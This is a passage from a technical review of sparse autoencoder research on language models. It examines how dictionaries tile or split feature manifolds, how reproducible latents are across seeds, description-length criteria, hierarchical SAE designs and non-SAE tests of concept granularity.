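This calculation uses the best possible strengths, which a real encoder can only approximate. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle and found the same pattern of shorter arcs and slightly lower loss. Researchers call this pattern tiling.

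### When tiling uses up the dictionary

Tiling a manifold affects the rest of the dictionary because an SAE has a limited number of latents. If adding another latent to a common manifold lowers the loss more than adding a first latent for a rare feature, the SAE with the lowest loss will divide the manifold further and leave the rare feature out.

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Brill (2024) to work out when this happens. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $L(n_i)$ the loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. The SAE has $N$ latents to distribute and minimises $\sum_i p_i L(n_i)$. Suppose that frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that loss falls with more latents as $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain on every feature that has latents, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$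 is constant and

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, further tiling soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary at any width, and that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would have latents for only about five times as many features.

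A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off features. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption. The main uncertainty, however, is $\beta$, which depends on the manifold's shape. In the researchers' experiments, adding latents kept reducing the loss up to dozens of latents for a circle and at least 10,000 for higher-dimensional spheres. But these shapes were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis.

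The encoder offers a likely explanation. A latent with threshold $t$ fires where $r\cos\varphi > t$, where $r$ is the activation's length and $\varphi$ its angle from the encoder direction. If $t = 0.9$, the latent fires within 26 degrees of that direction when $r = 1$, within 63 degrees when $r = 2$, and never when $r$ is below 0.9. A single threshold therefore can't select the same short arc at every length. Features in real models vary in strength, as Engels and colleagues saw for the weekdays. Michaud and colleagues regard this variation as probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

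Real dictionaries show little sign of tiling either. Very fine tiling would produce many nearly parallel decoder directions. In several Gemma Scope SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The researchers examined these latents in one SAE of about 262,000 latents and found that every such neighbour was dead. This check would miss coarser tiling, and the researchers leave the question open for real networks.

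### Capture, shattering and dilution

Instead of tiling a manifold, an SAE could use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinate axes, with all of them active everywhere on the manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this "capture" and require that the group have no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. A circle spans two dimensions, so the limit is two latents, even though a single angle specifies a position on it.

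Tiling can take two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and the latents rarely fire together. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire at each point, and covering the whole manifold takes many more latents than it has dimensions. Both can reconstruct the activations accurately, so reconstruction error alone doesn't reveal which one has occurred.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, low reconstruction error implies capture. For a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions, the dictionary must contain $k$ latents whose directions span exactly those dimensions, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is one third for a circle and about 0.09 for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts. Many real dictionaries have pairs that are far more similar. The theorem also replaces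 the trained encoder with an idealised search for the best latents, which can give them negative strengths. Real latents cannot be negative, so even a circle centred on zero needs at least three of them. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce a dictionary that meets these conditions.

To see what training produces, the researchers built artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed six versions of each in a 128-dimensional space, made each input by adding points from four of the 48 shapes, and trained SAEs with 512 latents. Their measure of capture was highest when the SAE used about four latents per input. Unrelated shapes shared latents when it used fewer, and many redundant latents fired at each point when it used more. Even the best setting didn't fully capture the shapes, because four of them span about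 ten dimensions on average, which is more than four latents can reconstruct.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of 32,768 and 65,536. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold spans, which they interpreted as dilution. These figures are averages over manifolds and designs, so some combinations may have come closer to capture.

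Individual latents do not always divide a concept into neighbouring pieces. Years lay along a helix, and most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent that fires on 1905, 1915 and 1925 does not represent a period of history, and suggests that the model treats years partly as numerals. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue and lightness as its coordinates, and some latents responded to several separate hues.

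To test whether the manifolds affect the model's output, the researchers averaged activations within ranges of each concept, such as bands of temperature, and moved the activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. However, the output also changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, where Gupta and colleagues found almost no activations from ordinary text. Smooth steering is therefore weak evidence that a concept is continuous rather than an ordered set of separate concepts.

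### Finding the family behind the pieces

If latents divide a manifold, someone who examines them one at a time will not see it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover manifolds by recording which latents fire on each input and fitting an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires and $-1$ if it does not, the model gives each pattern the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

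The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together after controlling for the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution a mix of both. Latents with strong couplings of either sign are therefore candidates for the same manifold.

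In an SAE with 32,768 latents, this method found separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In a smaller comparison, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings clearly showed which latents belonged together, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues used that similarity to find the weekday circle, so their method may miss other manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues still call their own method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

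A group also might not be continuous. Latents for separate dog breeds would exclude each other too, so they would have the same negative couplings as latents that shatter a manifold. The Ising model can suggest which latents form a group, but we have to look at the activations between them to learn whether the group is continuous.

### Which boundaries are missing

For character counts, the boundaries between latents don't correspond to boundaries between concepts in the model, because the curve that represents the counts continues smoothly through them. Gurnee and colleagues nonetheless found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve in almost the same places, and call this division "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line fixes the pattern, since no count comes before it. A circle has no such starting point. The result shows that a wider dictionary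 need not divide a manifold more finely.

Some splitting did occur, but along a different property. Three latents covered the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters. One fired at all line widths, another mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. A model has to combine the character count with the line width to predict a line break, so the differences between these latents may reflect a real distinction, although the limits of their shared range don't reflect one.

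The family as a whole may still have a definite boundary, such as one between character counts and colours. Bhalla and colleagues found separate groups for colour and temperature, which is some evidence of such boundaries, but they did not test where either family ends. That test would require borderline inputs, such as "a heated argument", to see whether they activate the temperature latents.

Character counts are the clearest continuous case, and a model's estimate of the average of a set of numbers is another. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that these estimates lie along a curve in activation space. Moving the activation in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 made the predicted numbers much too spread out by the time their average reached 500. Moving along the curve instead changed the average and kept the spread about right. The intermediate points on the curve therefore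 correspond to real intermediate estimates.

Temperature and colour are plausible candidates, but the evidence for them rests more on smooth steering, a test that weekdays also pass. All of these are quantities or scales that people already describe with numbers or an ordering. None of these experiments shows that mathematics and its branches, or names and places, are continuous in the same way. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and found few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

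## Can any one level of detail be singled out as the right one?

Even if mathematics and its branches are separate concepts, a researcher who studies them with an SAE has to choose a width, and the training loss doesn't single one out. A width could be chosen on other grounds, since there might be one at which every training run produces the same latents, or one that scores best on a measure other than the loss. Some researchers avoid the choice by training one dictionary that contains several levels of detail.

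### Changing only the seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an SAE recovered the model's own units, a new seed should give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 32,768 latents each and the same eight billion tokens in the same order, but different seeds.

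The comparison used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity between partners is as high as possible. The algorithm was run once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this standard, and only 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

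Leask and colleagues found far more agreement. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7.

Different matching rules probably explain little of the gap. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose's figure hardly changed when they also allowed sharing, and they found that encoder and decoder similarities usually rise and fall together. They point instead to the dictionaries' width and design. Wider dictionaries agreed less in their Pythia experiments, and most of the GPT-2 dictionaries were narrower than theirs. The GPT-2 dictionaries also used the standard sparsity penalty, while theirs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

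In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of SAE design alone. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and always counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder similarity with any latent in that run was at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

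| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The result for the standard penalty is compatible with Leask and colleagues' 94%. But design can't explain the whole gap, because with an L0 of 64, a TopK latent in GPT-2 reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average, still well above the 42% for Pythia. In the table, the design with the most stable latents also reconstructs the activations least accurately.

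The width that gives the most reproducible latents also varies across models and layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened TopK dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents at layer 4 of GPT-2 fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. At layer 10 it rose slightly, from 3.1% to 4.0%, and at layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could be wrong. In the earlier parent-and-child example, the best SAE absorbs the parent feature, so well-trained SAEs should make the same mistake regardless of seed. But checking reproducibility catches some failures that checking readability misses. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few latents recurred, although automatic descriptions of those latents could still score highly.

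### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

For their closest look at unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the TopK design with 96 seeds. Latents tended to appear either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for their firing less than half as often. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Div", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. The usual test of absorption also concerns spelling, so it may draw on one of the least reproducible parts of a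 dictionary.

Some latents that do not recur in a second run are still easy to interpret. In one of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have learned that a latent like the first could exist.

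Although the individual directions differ between runs, they lie in much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted a subspace to the unstable directions from one run and found that it also approximated those from other runs well. They measured subspace size by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. Out of 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Because the unstable latents use more than half of the dimensions, the agreement between runs is less striking than it may sound.

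An experiment with artificial data shows how this pattern could arise. Each activation had 32 dimensions and combined eight of 100 features. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared from one run to another only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane much better than chance.

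Those 20 features were as fixed as the rest, so a latent that does not reappear in another run is not evidence that the model lacks a definite concept. Latents would be similarly unstable if different runs divided a manifold in different places. We would therefore expect unstable latents both from separate features crowded into a few dimensions and from a continuous family.

Reproducible latents can at least form a dictionary of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But some latents moved to less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

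### Matching a latent with several others

A similarity threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, which suits split latents badly. Suvorikova and colleagues compare the firing patterns of latents $j$ and $k$ by

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{E[z_j^2]\,E[z_k^2]}},$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. The value is 1 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together. Suppose that a latent in one dictionary corresponds to four latents in another, each of which fires at the original strength on its own quarter of the inputs. Each has a $\rho$ of only 0.5 with the original. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore find no match, even though the four together reproduce the original exactly.

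The researchers' method, published in November 2026, allows partial matches. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to move goods from one set of places to another. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, and moving a unit of mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ carries a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$. The method finds the plan that turns one dictionary's masses into the other's with the lowest total penalty, with a small adjustment that spreads the mass more evenly. This plan shows how much of each latent corresponds to each latent in the other dictionary.

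In the example of the four latents, each receives a quarter of the original's mass. If a specific latent has absorbed part of a general one, it receives the corresponding part of the general latent's mass. These results are exact only in idealised cases, because in a full dictionary all the other latents compete for the same mass.

Suvorikova and colleagues describe two SAEs, trained on a tiny language model for children's stories, that each had a latent firing mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 55% of the mass the other received. Whether they are the same feature therefore depends on which latent one starts from, as it would if one category lay inside a broader one. The researchers caution that such shares don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or effect on the model.

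They then compared SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on GPT-2 Small and two other models. The strongest latents, which supplied half of the total squared activation, accounted for 16 to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which supplied only 10%, accounted for 28 to 40%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents contribute relatively little. Measured agreement therefore depends on whether one counts all latents equally or weights them by how strongly they fire.

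### The shortest description

Instead of asking which dictionary recurs, we can ask which one describes the activations most briefly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend by transmitting the active latents and their strengths. The friend also needs the decoder, but the sender has to transmit it only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible. If $L_0$ latents are active, the dictionary has $D$ entries, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

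$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of specifying which latent is active. A wider dictionary makes each latent more expensive to specify but may need fewer of them.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each latent's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent, so it shortens the message only if it lowers L0 by about three at the same accuracy. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

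At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but specifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 because they multiply the two bracketed terms in their formula instead of adding them.) The SAE has the shortest message of the three, but it is the only one that loses information.

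A more exact calculation uses how often each latent fires. If we ignore strengths, a latent that fires on a share $p$ of inputs costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. Take two features, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
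|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Using three latents always lowers L0, but it lowers description length only if A and B occur together often enough to justify a latent for the combination. Minimizing description length can therefore limit splitting in cases where maximizing sparsity would not.

This doesn't always recover the features that produced the data. With three colours and three shapes in equal proportions, the six latents for single colours and shapes take 5.51 bits, while the nine for combinations take 4.53. The calculation treats each latent separately and ignores that a blue shape can't also be red. A code that used this fact would take 3.17 bits with either dictionary, so there would be no reason to prefer one.

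Hierarchies have a similar problem. In the absorption example, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Encoding separate latents for them takes 1.098 bits, but only 1.008 if the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Description length, like sparsity, then favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a different code reverses this result. If the message includes information about the child only when the parent is active, it takes 0.992 bits. The choice between the absorbed and the faithful dictionary therefore depends on whether the code already allows for a hierarchy.

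Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, description length was lowest at an intermediate width, where the latents resembled pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small parts of digits, and wider ones had latents that looked almost like whole digits. For these images, the method singles out a sensible level of detail. But the best level may change with how much error one accepts, and the shortest description of a language model's activations need not use the units the model computes with.

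### Scores that favour different widths

Researchers more often judge SAEs by their performance on particular tasks, and the best width varies with the task. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions from each of their eight SAEs and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained. The share rose steadily with width, from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304.

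In a test of concept removal by Leask and colleagues, narrower dictionaries tended to score higher, though scores did not fall with every increase in size. For each class of text, the researchers removed up to 50 of the most relevant latents. A dictionary scored well if this made a probe for that class less accurate without affecting the probes for other classes. A likely reason for the trend is that 50 latents cover less of a concept once it has split into many parts. When the researchers instead used a single latent to classify texts, such as by the sentiment of a review, the effect of width varied among the eight datasets.

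Results from SAEBench follow the same pattern. According to the summary in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, larger dictionaries consistently reconstruct activations better, but their performance on other tasks often levels off or declines. Absorption and hedging also trade off against each other. Picking a width from these scores requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and nothing in the model determines those weights.

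### Several levels in one dictionary

The Matryoshka SAEs mentioned earlier contain several widths at once. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors of their nested dictionaries,

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|h - \hat h_m\|_2^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of widths and $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The early latents have to work without help from the later ones, so they tend to represent broad, common features.

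The earlier parent-and-child example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has room only for the parent latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent is present, the inner dictionary misses only the child, so the average squared error is 0.05. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing when both are present, and the error doubles to 0.10. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, this added error outweighs the reduction in the penalty from absorption. The narrow inner dictionaries still encourage hedging.

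*Attribution-Guided Distillation* reports that in SAEBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs. Their performance on the other tasks stayed level or improved as the SAEs grew. But they take more computation to train, and their reconstructions tend to be less accurate.

Matryoshka SAEs also don't reliably find the same broad latents in every run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* tries to isolate a lasting core of latents by retraining a Matryoshka SAE seven times. After each round, it keeps the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and copies their encoder directions into the next round. Of about 65,000 latents in the dictionary, 197 survived the last two selections. Since each round began with the previous core in place, this shows that those latents remained useful, but not that independent runs would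 find them.

*Tree SAE* makes the hierarchy explicit. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The top level has to reconstruct the activation as accurately as possible, and each lower level improves the reconstruction. Training periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

In tests on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents, both Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE at every sparsity level tried. The Tree SAE also reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two. Its main drawback is that many of its latents never fire.

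*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discourages splitting and absorption without building a hierarchy. Its method, consistency regularisation, penalises pairs of latents with similar directions. For each pair, the penalty adds the square roots of the two latents' total squared activations over a batch of inputs. With the same parent and child, and averages in place of totals, this sum is 0.72 for separate latents and 0.76 after absorption, so the penalty favours separate latents. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. But the method assumes that latents with similar directions are fragments of one feature, so if a model really has two similar concepts, the penalty discourages representing them separately.

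### A hierarchy by design

A Tree SAE returns a tree however the model organises its concepts, just as an ordinary SAE returns a flat list, so the tree alone can't show that the concepts are nested. Lower absorption can't show this either, because these designs discourage absorption whether or not the concepts are nested.

*Tree SAE* also shows how easily a false hierarchy can appear. Researchers often identify a parent by checking that it fires whenever the child does. One latent for times, such as weekdays and mornings, passed this test as the parent of a latent for Republicans and Democrats, because it fired weakly on political words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on about 20% of all tokens and passed as the parent of many unrelated latents.

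To exclude such cases, *Tree SAE* also requires both latents' directions to resemble a reference direction for the child concept. Many more pairs meet both conditions in its trees than in the other designs, though some pairs still fail. The reference direction comes from a probe trained to predict when the child latent fires, so the test checks whether the two latents are related but not whether the model has a concept corresponding to the child. A tree would be stronger evidence if it recurred across seeds but did not appear in artificial data without a hierarchy.

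Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a width that suits the task does not depend on settling this question. Paulo and Belrose similarly see an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space into categories that can be divided further. Someone who wants to remove a whole topic from a model may prefer a few broad latents, while someone looking for rare concepts needs a wide dictionary. Neither choice implies that the model has concepts at only that level.

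This advice is easiest to follow when performance on the task can be scored, which usually requires labelled examples. But a researcher who has labels may not need an SAE. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation*, SAEBench found that simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often match or outperform SAE latents when labels are available. The clearest advantage of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, but then no such score exists to guide the choice of width.

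## What do tests without a sparse autoencoder say about how finely models divide concepts?

We can't determine from SAE scores which level of detail is the model's own, so we need tests that don't rely on a dictionary. A probe can show that a distinction is readable from the activations. An intervention can show that the model uses the distinction, if changing the activations along it changes the output. A training history can show when the model's behaviour began to reflect the distinction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom. In each of these tests the researcher chooses the distinction in advance, so it is easier to confirm a proposed boundary than to discover one.

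### Verb classes during training

A model could learn general concepts first and refine them, or it could start from single words and generalise. Linguists have long debated the same question about children. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tests which happens in GPT-2 Small, using 450 snapshots from 400,000 training steps.

Their materials were about 4,650 sentences with verbs from four classes. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" take a recipient after "to", while verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk" take a destination. The other two classes take "with": one contains verbs such as "speak" and "meet", the other verbs such as "spray" and "load". The researchers cut off each sentence just before the noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the", and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. They averaged these for each verb and compared verbs by their Jensen–Shannon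 divergence,

$$D(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\big[H(P) + H(Q)\big],$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the average predictions for two verbs and $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

By this measure, the model has learned something about a class once its verbs are significantly closer to one another than to the verbs of the other class with the same preposition. It has learned something about individual verbs once verbs within a class diverge. For the "give" and motion verbs, differences between classes appeared about 50 steps before differences within them. For the other pair of classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. They compared it with a simple model that only counts the words that follow each verb. In that model, individual verbs diverged before the classes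 separated.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, obtained the class-first order from learners that have no classes at all. Each learner estimates a verb's predictions from that verb's data alone. Suppose it begins by giving all $V$ tokens the same probability and moves smoothly towards the true distribution $P_i$ for verb $i$. After a fraction $a$ of the way, its estimate is $(1-a)/V + aP_i$. While $a$ is small, the divergence between verbs $i$ and $j$ is approximately

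$$D_{ij} \approx a^2\,\frac{V}{8}\sum_t \big(P_i(t) - P_j(t)\big)^2 .$$

All the divergences grow by the same factor, so their ranking hardly changes. The test for classes depends only on this ranking, so the learner can pass it almost immediately. The test for single verbs requires the average divergence within classes to pass a fixed threshold, which takes longer. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, this smooth learner appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs and single verbs first in 12%.

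They also simulated a learner that counts tokens, starting from a count of $k$ for each one. When $k$ was 0.1 or less, single verbs came first in at least 98% of runs, because a few chance observations made the verbs look very different. When $k$ was 1, classes came first in 70% of runs. The order therefore depends on how much single observations change the learner's estimates. GPT-2 may still learn classes first, but the order of these two events doesn't establish that.

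Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated. Learning which words follow "give" already involves learning what "give" has in common with "sell", so a model could behave as if it had a class without representing the class separately.

Jian and Manning's results on relative clauses are more direct evidence about granularity. In "the person that Optimus spoke with", there is a gap after "with" because "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 began to recognise such gaps at about training step 950 for verbs like "speak" and about step 1,900 for verbs like "give". A model with one general concept of these gaps could apply it to all verbs at once, so the delay suggests that GPT-2 learned the category one verb class at a time. But the researchers acknowledge that differences in how often the constructions occur could also explain the order. They also tested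 only one architecture, in English, on constructions that involve verbs.

### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

Predictions can look the same whether or not a model represents classes, so Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined the representations themselves. They asked how much of the representation of "walk" as a verb belongs to "walk" in any use, how much to verbs in general, and how much to this particular combination. If $M_{ic}$ is the average activation for word $i$ in class $c$, they write

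$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The item component $\alpha_i$ is the word's average minus $\mu$, and the class component $\beta_c$ is the class's average minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is what remains. If changing from noun to verb moved every word's activation by the same vector, the interaction would be zero.

The averages also contain noise from the particular sentences a word appears in. To remove it, the researchers split each word's occurrences in half, decomposed each half separately, and measured only what the two halves had in common.

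They applied this method to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One comparison used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and the other used 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table gives the range across the six models at the final layer.

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
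| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

These shares exclude variation from one sentence to the next, which accounts for 56 to 72% of all the variation among tokens.

The class component can be small even if class matters, because 78 words can differ in many directions and two classes in only one. Comparing the class component with the interaction is more informative, because together they make up the difference between a word's noun and verb uses. In all six models, more than half of this difference was specific to the individual word, so a single "verb" direction would miss that part.

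The interaction still contains information about the class. After removing the item component and the shared class direction, the researchers trained a probe to separate a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probe was right 90 to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The item and class components, by contrast, were nearly perpendicular, and removing the class direction left more than 99% of the item component intact.

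If a wide dictionary has a latent for "walk" as a verb, that latent may therefore reflect something real in the activations. But the researchers did not intervene on the interaction, so we don't know whether the models use it. Some of the interaction may reflect differences in meaning, since many words mean different things as nouns and as verbs.

Networks can learn an interaction between words and classes even when their effects simply add up in the training language. Small networks with ReLU, trained on an artificial language of this kind, developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. The interaction was small, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks.

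### The geometry of general and specific concepts

Nouns and verbs are separate classes, but some concepts contain others, as "animal" contains "mammal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what the vectors for such nested concepts should look like. Adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make the model more likely to name an animal, without changing the relative odds of naming a mammal or a bird. If those odds changed, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

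At its last step, a language model gives each token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h \cdot g(y))$, where $h$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is the token's output vector. Adding $tv$ to $h$ changes the log-odds of token $y$ against token $y'$ by

$$t\,v \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y')\big).$$

For the odds among animals to stay the same, every animal word must have the same dot product with $v$. With suitable vector lengths, it follows that

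$$v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{bird}}, \qquad v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}} .$$

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They report that the vectors fit the predicted geometry.

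Before measuring angles, they rescaled the output vectors to vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that whitening and the high dimension of the space are enough to produce the right angles. The same right angles appeared between emotions such as joy and sadness, in categories of random objects, and even with untrained output vectors.

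For example, suppose that six tokens have perpendicular unit vectors, and that we group tokens a, b and c into a category whose vector is the average of theirs. The dot product of the category's vector with a's vector is 1/3, and so is the category vector's squared length. The difference between the two vectors is therefore perpendicular to the category's vector, even though we chose the category arbitrarily.

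In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. In one of them, concepts paired with random parents no longer showed the right angle. This rules out that any two vectors would pass the test, but it doesn't address the example above, where the right angle appears because the category includes the token. Random parents should fail anyway, because if two unrelated vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between one of them and the step from it to the other is about −0.71, not zero.

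*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) provides better evidence that the geometry is real and a simpler explanation of it. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. Nava and Wyart prove that, for regular trees, word vectors built from these co-occurrence statistics separate the broad branches first and the finer branches later.

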